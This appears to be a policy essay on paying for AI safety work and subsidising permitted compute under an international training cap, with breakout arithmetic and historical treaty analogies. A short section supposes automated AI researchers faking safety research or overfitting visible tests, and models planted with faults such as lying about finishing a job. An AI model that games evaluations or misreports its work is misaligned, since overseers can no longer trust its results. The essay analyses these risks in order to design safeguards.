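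Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) why rewards can do harm in such cases. If a school pays teachers for their pupils' test scores, they may spend less time encouraging curiosity, which no test measures. The problem arises when one person does both jobs and time spent on one comes at the expense of the other. In the simplest version of their model, the best bonus for each unit of measured work is

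*b = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))*

Here *B₁* and *B₂* are the values of extra effort on the measured and unmeasured jobs. *C₁₁* and *C₂₂* are how quickly each job becomes tiring, and *C₁₂* is how much harder effort on one job makes effort on the other. *r* is the worker's dislike of risk, and *σ²* is the amount of luck in the measurement.

Suppose *B₁* is 10, *B₂* is 12, and *C₁₁*, *C₂₂* and *rσ²* are all 1. If the jobs don't interfere with each other (*C₁₂* is zero), the best bonus is 5. If *C₁₂* is 0.5, the best bonus falls to about 2.3. If *C₁₂* stays at 0.5 and the value of the unmeasured job, *B₂*, rises to 20, the best bonus is zero, and the employer should pay a fixed salary and hope that the worker cares about the job.

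An AI company is in the teacher's position if a government pays it for passing a list of tests. It can train its model to pass them or search for dangers that aren't on the list. If the search matters more, a large bonus for passing the tests could make the model less safe. Grants to researchers whom other experts respect are a crude way to pay, but they avoid this problem. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest separating the jobs. A government could pay one team for every known fault it fixes and put another on salary to look for new kinds.

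### Could AI researchers make safety measurable?

AI systems may do much of this research themselves, and Plan A depends on it. Once they match the best human experts, the plan is to hold them at that level and have a vast number of them work on alignment for about ten years. Since these systems may not be fully aligned, Astral Codex Ten says an early task is to get them to do good research and "not try to fake it". Researchers would also deliberately create some misaligned systems, under tight control, to see how they behave.

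Evaluators could score automated researchers on how well they repair models with deliberate faults. Suppose evaluators build 100 models, each with a known fault, such as lying about whether it has finished a job. They show the researchers 50 of the models and keep the other 50 secret. The researchers can try thousands of repairs on the first 50 because they get a score back each time. The government then pays only for repairs that also work on the secret models. If a method fixes 45 of the visible faults but only 15 of the secret ones, the researchers have mostly learned to pass the visible test, and the government should base the payment on the 15 secret faults they fixed.

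This would make one part of safety research measurable enough for prizes or a promise to buy. But the same evaluators produce both the secret and the visible faults, and a much more capable system may go wrong in a way that none of them imagined. Fast automated work could also worsen the problem that Holmström and Milgrom describe. A human team paid by the score may lose interest in the test and move on to more important work, whereas thousands of AI agents can keep improving the score indefinitely. A good score is therefore decent evidence that a method repairs known faults, but a much weaker reason to let anyone train a more powerful model.

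### Risk-weighted permits

Christoph would reward safety through the permits. For each training run, a developer would need permits equal to the run's compute multiplied by a risk weight, which is lower if evaluators find better safeguards. He proposes no figures, but suppose an ordinary developer has a weight of 1 and a careful one has 0.8. With 1,000 permits each, the ordinary developer could use 1,000 units of compute and the careful one 1,250 (1,000 ÷ 0.8).

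If every developer earned a weight of 0.8, total compute would be 25% above what the regulator intended. Giving careless developers a higher weight doesn't fully solve this. Suppose two developers have 500 permits each, one with a weight of 0.8 and the other with 1.2. Together they may use 625 plus 417 units, or 1,042, which is still above the intended 1,000. Trading can raise the total further. A permit covers 50% more compute for the careful developer, so that developer can usually outbid the other, and if it buys all the permits, the total is 1,250.

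Christoph could answer that the scheme is meant to limit risk, like the rule that banks must hold more capital against riskier loans. A weight of 0.8 implies that 1,250 units used by a careful developer are as dangerous as 1,000 used by an ordinary one. If that is right, the extra units don't push risk above the limit. But the regulator has to put a number on safety, which nobody can measure well. If the true weight is 0.95, those 1,250 units are as dangerous as about 1,190 ordinary ones. People who fear superintelligence would worry more that the extra compute might let a careful developer build a system too capable for anyone to control. Good safeguards for today's models wouldn't help much with such a system.

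Developers would also have a large financial stake in the weight. If permits cost $3 for each chip-hour, as in the example, a company that trains on a million chips would save $5.3 billion a year by lowering its weight from 1 to 0.8. Developers would spend some of that money on better safeguards and some on persuading evaluators.

The regulator can protect the cap by adjusting the number of permits to the weights it expects. If it expects every developer to earn a weight of 0.8, it can issue 800 permits, and total compute stays at 1,000. But then a developer gains only by having a lower weight than its competitors, which gives it a reason to keep a good safety technique to itself.

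A cash refund avoids most of these problems. Every developer would need one permit for each unit of compute, and those with good safeguards would get back up to 20% of what they paid. The reward would be about the same size as under a weight of 0.8, but the cap would stay at 1,000 units whatever the evaluators decided. A mistake by the evaluators would waste public money without allowing more training. If the refund depended on a fixed standard, developers could share techniques without losing the refund.

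### Paying in cash or in compute

Governments face the same choice with other rewards for safety work. If a government rewards a company by issuing additional frontier permits, it loosens the cap. If it takes the permits from other developers, the cap stays the same, but the company may use them to train something more dangerous. A company can also use a cash reward to bid for permits, but because the number of permits is fixed, its bids only raise the price.

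Some safety researchers do need compute, because they run experiments on large models. A government could reserve 1% of the capped stock for them, or 50,000 chips in the example. It would give up about $1.3 billion a year by not selling those permits, the same amount the levy raises. In principle, researchers could do as well with the cash, since they could rent the chips they needed and spend the rest on salaries. Reserved chips are better if companies refuse to rent to researchers who might embarrass them, or if an experiment is risky enough to need a specially secured building. In both cases the government should lend the chips only for the length of an approved project, with limits on converting them to other uses.

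### Whether companies should pay for their own safety

It may seem wrong to pay AI companies for safety, because making a dangerous product safe is part of the cost of building it. A chemical company has to make its factory safe at its own expense, and few people think it deserves a bonus for doing so. Paying AI companies would also make dangerous work more profitable, and a company that refused to test its models without payment would be behaving rather like Cohen's kidnapper.

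This objection seems right about a company's own models and buildings, but a duty has little effect until the law imposes it. The voluntary accord of September 2026 only says that the companies "believe" each of them "should" adopt certain controls and audits. A former official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies says in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that any government lawyer would strike out both words. He adds that nothing in the accord changes the companies' commercial incentives.

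The objection is weaker for tools that everyone can use. Suppose a new method of testing models would cost $50 million to develop and would be worth $10 million to each of ten companies. Together they would gain $100 million, but no company will spend $50 million to gain $10 million, and each would rather wait for another to do it. A law requiring every company to test its own models wouldn't solve this, because each would probably develop a cheaper and worse method, and regulators couldn't compare the results. Economists call such a tool a public good, because one company's use of it leaves just as much for the others and it is hard to make users pay.

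A levy can satisfy both sides of this argument. If each of the ten companies pays $5 million, the industry bears the cost, which meets the objection, and every company is still $5 million better off. The government can then require that the results be open to everyone, as the FlexHEG designs are.

Verification gives a further reason to collect the money centrally. Baker and colleagues assume that a government might enlist its own chip designers, manufacturers and data centres to deceive foreign inspectors. If those companies bought their own monitoring equipment, they could choose lenient suppliers. An international fund could choose the suppliers instead, and pay them the same whether or not they found a violation.

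## Paying for compute that the cap permits

Supporters of a cap want people to keep using the compute it permits, so the ordinary incentive argument applies to that compute. But a chip used to answer doctors' questions can often be used later to help train a prohibited model.

### Which uses need help

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted lets people keep running existing models. It also lets anyone do research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, medical diagnosis and climate modelling. The agreement's technical body could even approve runs above 10^24 FLOP for medical technology or self-driving cars.

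Some valuable science needs less compute than the draft's lowest limit, 10^22 FLOP. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, trained for about 11 days on 128 of Google's TPU v3 processor cores. Even at full speed, those cores would have performed about 7.5 × 10^21 FLOP in that time.

Runs of this size are also cheap. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a run of 10^22 FLOP takes about 2,800 chip-hours. That costs $5,600 at the replacement cost of $2 per chip-hour in the earlier example, or $14,000 at the $5 price under a cap of five million chips. A run of 10^24 FLOP would cost $560,000 or $1.4 million. Failed attempts and experiments add to these costs, but a drug company could afford them without public money.

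Businesses already pay to run existing models, and the price of a given amount of AI output falls by 98% a year, according to Astral Codex Ten. A cap that restricts better chips and algorithms would slow that decline, but it wouldn't create a general shortage of paying customers.

Private demand falls short when the people who benefit can't pay. Suppose an hour of chip time spent on a rare disease is worth $6 to the public, but the laboratory can afford only $1. The grant it needs depends on the cap:

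| Situation | Price per hour | Grant | Effect of the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training ceiling has left many chips idle | $1.20 | $0.20 | The laboratory uses a spare chip |
| Companies may add chips freely | $2 | $1 | Companies build slightly more |
| The stock is fixed at five million | $5 | $4 | The laboratory outbids another customer |

In the last row, the grant takes the chip from work worth about $5 an hour, so it makes sense only because the research is worth more. Research worth $4 an hour would justify a grant if companies could build another chip, but not if they can't.

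In all three situations, the government does better to pay the laboratory than the chip owner, because a subsidy for data centres would also cover computing hours that banks and advertisers were going to buy anyway. Paying for new hardware makes sense only if the cap leaves room for more chips and society wants more of them than demand from supported users would bring about. The draft agreement leaves a little room, since its optional limit on chip production is meant to allow for replacement and modest growth in approved uses.

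### How quickly permitted chips could break the ceiling

If 16 H100s can finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in two years, 100,000 of them would need under three hours at the same speed per chip. But the ceiling is deliberately low, so a run of 10^27 FLOP, about the size of the largest today, may better indicate the danger.

| H100s working together | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
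| 16 | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 117 days |
| 1 million | 17 minutes | 12 days |

These times are optimistic for large clusters, which waste more time on coordination. They also leave out preparation. A government that abandons the agreement has to remove the inspectors, reconnect the chips and assemble its data and engineers. Its breakout time is roughly

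*T = P + F / (n × s)*

where *P* is the preparation time, *F* is the number of operations in the run, *n* is the number of chips and *s* is the number of operations each chip performs per unit of time.

A subsidy for ordinary chips increases *n*, which matters most where *n* is small. If a country with 20,000 H100s gains another 100,000, the time it needs for a run of 10^27 FLOP falls from 585 days to 97. The same addition would save about seven hours in a country that already has two million, so the subsidy could be reckless in the first country but nearly harmless in the second.

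Running a trained model can also be dangerous. Ansari describes a loophole in which a developer gets better results by letting a finished model do more computation for each answer, which no limit on training covers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that people could use a permitted model to do prohibited AI research. This needs relatively few chips, so inspectors would have to check what people ask the model to do on nearly every cluster capable of running it, and users might disguise their requests. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that existing models weren't obviously capable enough for such use to matter much. Models have improved since, and a subsidy for running them should take that into account.

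### Watching the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for enforcing international agreements on AI. They expect governments could prevent violations at declared sites, because operators would have to switch off any chips that inspectors couldn't check. They worry more about hidden sites. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. But the buildings it has identified house only 15% of the total, although it looked only for large ones. Satellites reliably find sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A subsidy for a few large declared sites is therefore much easier to police than one for hundreds of small ones.

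On-site inspection is the most mature safeguard, but it mainly provides warning. Koopmanschap and Barten's last resort is for the operator to cut power to the whole site, but in a breakout the operator would probably be working for the government breaking the agreement. They assess only technical feasibility, so this political problem is outside their scope.

A remote off-switch would help. Plan A would eventually let either the United States or China halt the chips in any data centre, and it would use cruder switches until the technology is ready. Ansari reviews one proposal in which a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. He thinks built-in off-switches still need research, and that many countries would refuse to give anyone else that much power over their computers.

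### Chips that can't train

If permitted chips could run models but not train them, most of the problem would go away. Bloomberg Law's *Google Cloud Debuts New AI Chips, Tools for Building Agents* (2026) reports that Google announced separate chips for training and running AI systems in April 2026. But the chips are separate mostly for efficiency. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* notes that "both chips can run various workloads", so a government shouldn't treat a chip as safe merely because its maker sells it for running models.

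The start-up Taalas has gone much further with its HC1 chip, which has one small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, built into its circuits and can't run any other. According to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*, Taalas says the chip produces almost 17,000 tokens a second for each user, nearly ten times as many as the fastest rival, though nobody has independently measured its speed. The owner can make small adjustments to the model, but the chip lacks the high-speed connections that large training runs depend on. Taalas presents leaving them out as a way to cut costs.

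The HC1 is a demonstration product, and the model inside it dates from 2024. Taalas plans to build a frontier model into its next generation of chips. A chip like that couldn't train a successor model, but it might still help with prohibited research, so inspectors would need to approve the model as well as the hardware.

A cap would make such chips a better investment. Their main drawback is that the built-in model soon becomes outdated, which would happen more slowly if nobody were allowed to train a better one. But the draft agreement restricts the design of more efficient AI chips, which seems to include these. Its supporters should probably add an exemption for chips that can run only an approved model.

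Plan A contains a similar idea for phones and laptops. If production of consumer chips were on track to double, governments might cap ordinary chips but allow unlimited numbers of chips redesigned so that they can't train AI. Manufacturers would then have a strong reason to redesign their chips, and taxpayers wouldn't have to pay for it.

### Slower connections

One compromise is to leave the chips unchanged but limit the connections between them, so that data moves quickly within groups of 128 chips and slowly between groups. Scher and Thiergart say that dozens to low hundreds of chips are enough to run a model efficiently, whereas large training runs link thousands.

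Suppose a company trains a model with 70 billion parameters on several groups of chips, each holding a full copy. Each time the groups combine their results, every group has to send about 140 gigabytes. This takes 140 seconds if connections between groups carry one gigabyte a second, a limit that American officials have raised for discussion. If each training step takes ten seconds and the groups combine results after every step, the chips sit idle more than 90% of the time. Combining results only once every 500 steps adds less than 3% to the training time.

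A limit of ten megabytes a second would be much more effective. Each exchange would take almost four hours, after less than an hour and a half of useful work. The connection could still carry more than two million tokens of text a second, far above what 128 chips are likely to produce with a large model. Developers could respond by compressing the data or combining results even less often, which is one reason the draft agreement restricts research on decentralised training.

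Decentralised training is still small in scale. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, and Astral Codex Ten puts the largest decentralised run at about 0.1% of frontier scale. Nobody has published a good estimate of how slow connections must be to prevent frontier training without hindering other work.

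Scher and Thiergart thought in 2025 that limits between servers could be ready in less than a year. Ansari calls limits built into chips speculative but considers external limits on cluster size a near-term option. These assessments are more similar than they look, because slowing the cables in a building is much easier than redesigning a chip. But cables are also easy to replace, so a government that breaks the agreement would lose only the time it takes to buy and install faster ones, which adds to *P* in the formula.

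### Battleships, cruisers and ocean liners

Navies faced a similar problem after the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped battleships and other large warships at 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The five countries scrapped dozens of ships and largely stopped building new ones for ten years.

The treaty's signatories could still build as many cruisers as they liked, provided none exceeded 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than eight inches. Aircraft carriers had a separate allowance of 135,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 81,000 for Japan. To save money, each country could also turn two of the large warships it would otherwise have scrapped into carriers of up to 33,000 tons.

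The cap on battleships worked for a long time, and the United States didn't start another until 1937. But navies put much of their effort into cruisers, which they typically built as large as the treaty allowed. A conference in 1927 failed to limit cruisers, but the London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the United States to 18 with eight-inch guns, Britain to 15 and Japan to 12. Japan then built four cruisers with slightly smaller guns, which that limit didn't cover, and designed them to take eight-inch guns later. It fitted the larger guns in 1939 and 1940, after leaving the treaty system.

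Carriers turned out to be more important than cruisers. The United States and Japan each converted two unfinished hulls into carriers, and both of Japan's took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. In 1922 most admirals still thought of carriers as support for battleships. Regulators could make the same mistake about compute if running existing models, which seems the safer activity now, becomes the main way to make AI more capable.

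Nobody had to subsidise the cruisers, because navies wanted them anyway. Japan's subsidy for two ocean liners is a closer parallel to subsidised compute. The Washington treaty had forbidden countries to prepare merchant ships for conversion into warships in peacetime, except by strengthening their decks for guns of up to six inches. After the treaty expired at the end of 1936, the Japanese navy paid 60% of the cost of the liners on condition that the builders made them easy to convert into aircraft carriers. It bought both in 1941 and put them into service as carriers the next year.

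That rule suggests checking whether the operator of a subsidised data centre has a commercial use for each feature the government pays for. A shipping company has no use for a liner's ability to become an aircraft carrier, so a government that pays for that ability is paying for conversion. A data centre used only to answer customers' questions has little need for a network that lets 100,000 chips work as one. A government could therefore pay for the chips but not the network.

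### Replacing the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer

The 1987 Montreal Protocol required countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals found in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. Governments later agreed to end production almost entirely, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in developing ones.

The American government gave companies free allowances based on what they had produced or imported in 1986. Since the limits would raise prices, the companies stood to make large profits without doing anything new. Congress therefore taxed the chemicals from 1990. The tax on the most common CFCs started at $1.37 a pound, more than they had cost before the limits, and reached $5.35 by 1995.

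The government rewarded the permitted product mainly by making the prohibited one expensive. The tax and the shrinking allowances made harmless substitutes more profitable, because companies could charge more for them and paid no tax on them. By the mid-1990s carmakers were using one called HFC-134a in air conditioners.

Developing countries also received direct help. In 1990 governments set up a Multilateral Fund with $160 million for its first three years, to be raised to $240 million if China and India joined, and both did. It has since provided more than $4 billion. The fund pays the extra cost of switching to a substitute, not the whole cost of a factory, and usually requires the owner to destroy the old equipment. It does not pay to convert factories built after July 1995, so nobody could profit by building a CFC factory and then asking for money to convert it.

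Countries have now phased out about 99% of the controlled chemicals, and the ozone layer is recovering, but the substitutes caused problems of their own. One early group, the HCFCs, still did some damage to ozone, and some factories could switch between making them and making CFCs. HFCs are harmless to ozone but warm the climate, so governments agreed in 2016 to cut those too. Rewards for a permitted product should therefore be easy to end when people learn more about it.

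In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. They detected the increase because the gas spreads through the atmosphere, and later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China. A hidden data centre leaves no such trace, so governments have more reason to make sure beforehand that subsidised chips can't be misused.

### A reactor for peaceful use

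Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promised to accept inspections and not to acquire such weapons, in return for a share in peaceful nuclear technology. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests a similar bargain for compute, in which only countries with certified AI regulation could import the most advanced chips.

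India shows how such help can go wrong. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply it with a 40-megawatt research reactor, and the United States supplied the heavy water the reactor needed. India promised to use them only for peaceful purposes, but the agreements didn't provide for international inspections. The reactor started up in 1960. India then built its own plant to extract plutonium from the used fuel. In May 1974 it used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear test, which it called a peaceful nuclear explosion.

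India never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Canada's offer came more than a decade before the treaty existed, so India's nuclear test is poor evidence that the treaty's bargain fails. Most countries that received peaceful nuclear technology haven't built a bomb, and inspectors now monitor over 700 declared nuclear facilities. The test is better evidence that a promise about purpose is too weak when the same equipment can serve peaceful and military purposes. A developer could stretch "medical research" to cover a training run for something else, as India stretched "peaceful" to cover a nuclear explosion.

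After 1974, suppliers of nuclear equipment agreed to require inspections and to be especially careful about selling plants that extract plutonium or enrich uranium. They kept selling ordinary power reactors. The equivalent for compute might be to offer access to approved models, or chips with slow connections, but not large training clusters.

Chip suppliers would have an advantage that Canada lacked, because a country that misused subsidised chips would need replacements within a few years, and many steps in making advanced chips depend on only one to three companies. The Indian reactor, by contrast, ran until 2010, long after Canada had ended its nuclear cooperation with India. But the suppliers' advantage helps little if the country can finish a dangerous training run in a few months.

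### Two data centres

The three cases, together with the arithmetic of breakout, suggest that a reward for permitted compute helps a cap if it meets these conditions:

- Users would otherwise buy too little of the work that society wants.
- The money doesn't pay for features that only prohibited training needs.
- The host country's breakout time stays longer than the time other governments need to notice and respond.
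- Inspections last as long as the chips do.
- The government can end the reward if the permitted use becomes dangerous.

Suppose a country with 20,000 H100s wants a data centre that runs an existing medical model for its clinics. Each chip-hour would bring the public 50 cents of benefit beyond what the clinics pay. Preparing for a breakout would take the country 30 days, and other governments would need 180 days to stop it. The dangerous run requires 10^27 FLOP, so without the data centre the country's breakout time is about 615 days.

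One company offers to build the centre with 100,000 H100s and a fast network. The chips cost $2 an hour and the clinics can pay $1.90, so the company needs a subsidy of 10 cents an hour, or $88 million a year, in return for $438 million of public benefit. The ordinary incentive argument favours accepting the offer, but the country's breakout time would fall to 127 days, which is less than other governments need.

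Slower connections might make the plan workable. If replacing them took another 60 days, breakout time would rise to 187 days, which leaves a margin of one week. A threefold improvement in algorithms would cut it to about 122 days, so the data centre would probably become unsafe within a year.

Another company offers to do the same work with chips that have the medical model built in. Investors worry that the hardware will become useless if doctors stop trusting the model, so they want a subsidy of 30 cents for the same work. This would cost $263 million a year, still well below the public benefit. The new chips can't train other models, so breakout time stays at 615 days. The government would pay an extra $175 million a year to avoid shortening it, which is probably a good price for anyone who takes the cap seriously.

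Even this data centre wouldn't keep the country safe forever. If algorithms improved threefold each year, after two years the 20,000 chips it already had would be enough for a breakout in about 95 days. But refusing the subsidy wouldn't prevent that, and the clinics would lose their service.

In a country with two million H100s, by contrast, the breakout time is about 36 days with or without the convertible data centre, which is already far too short. Paying extra for chips with a built-in model would therefore gain almost nothing. The government would do more good by spending the $175 million on slowing the connections between the chips the country already has.
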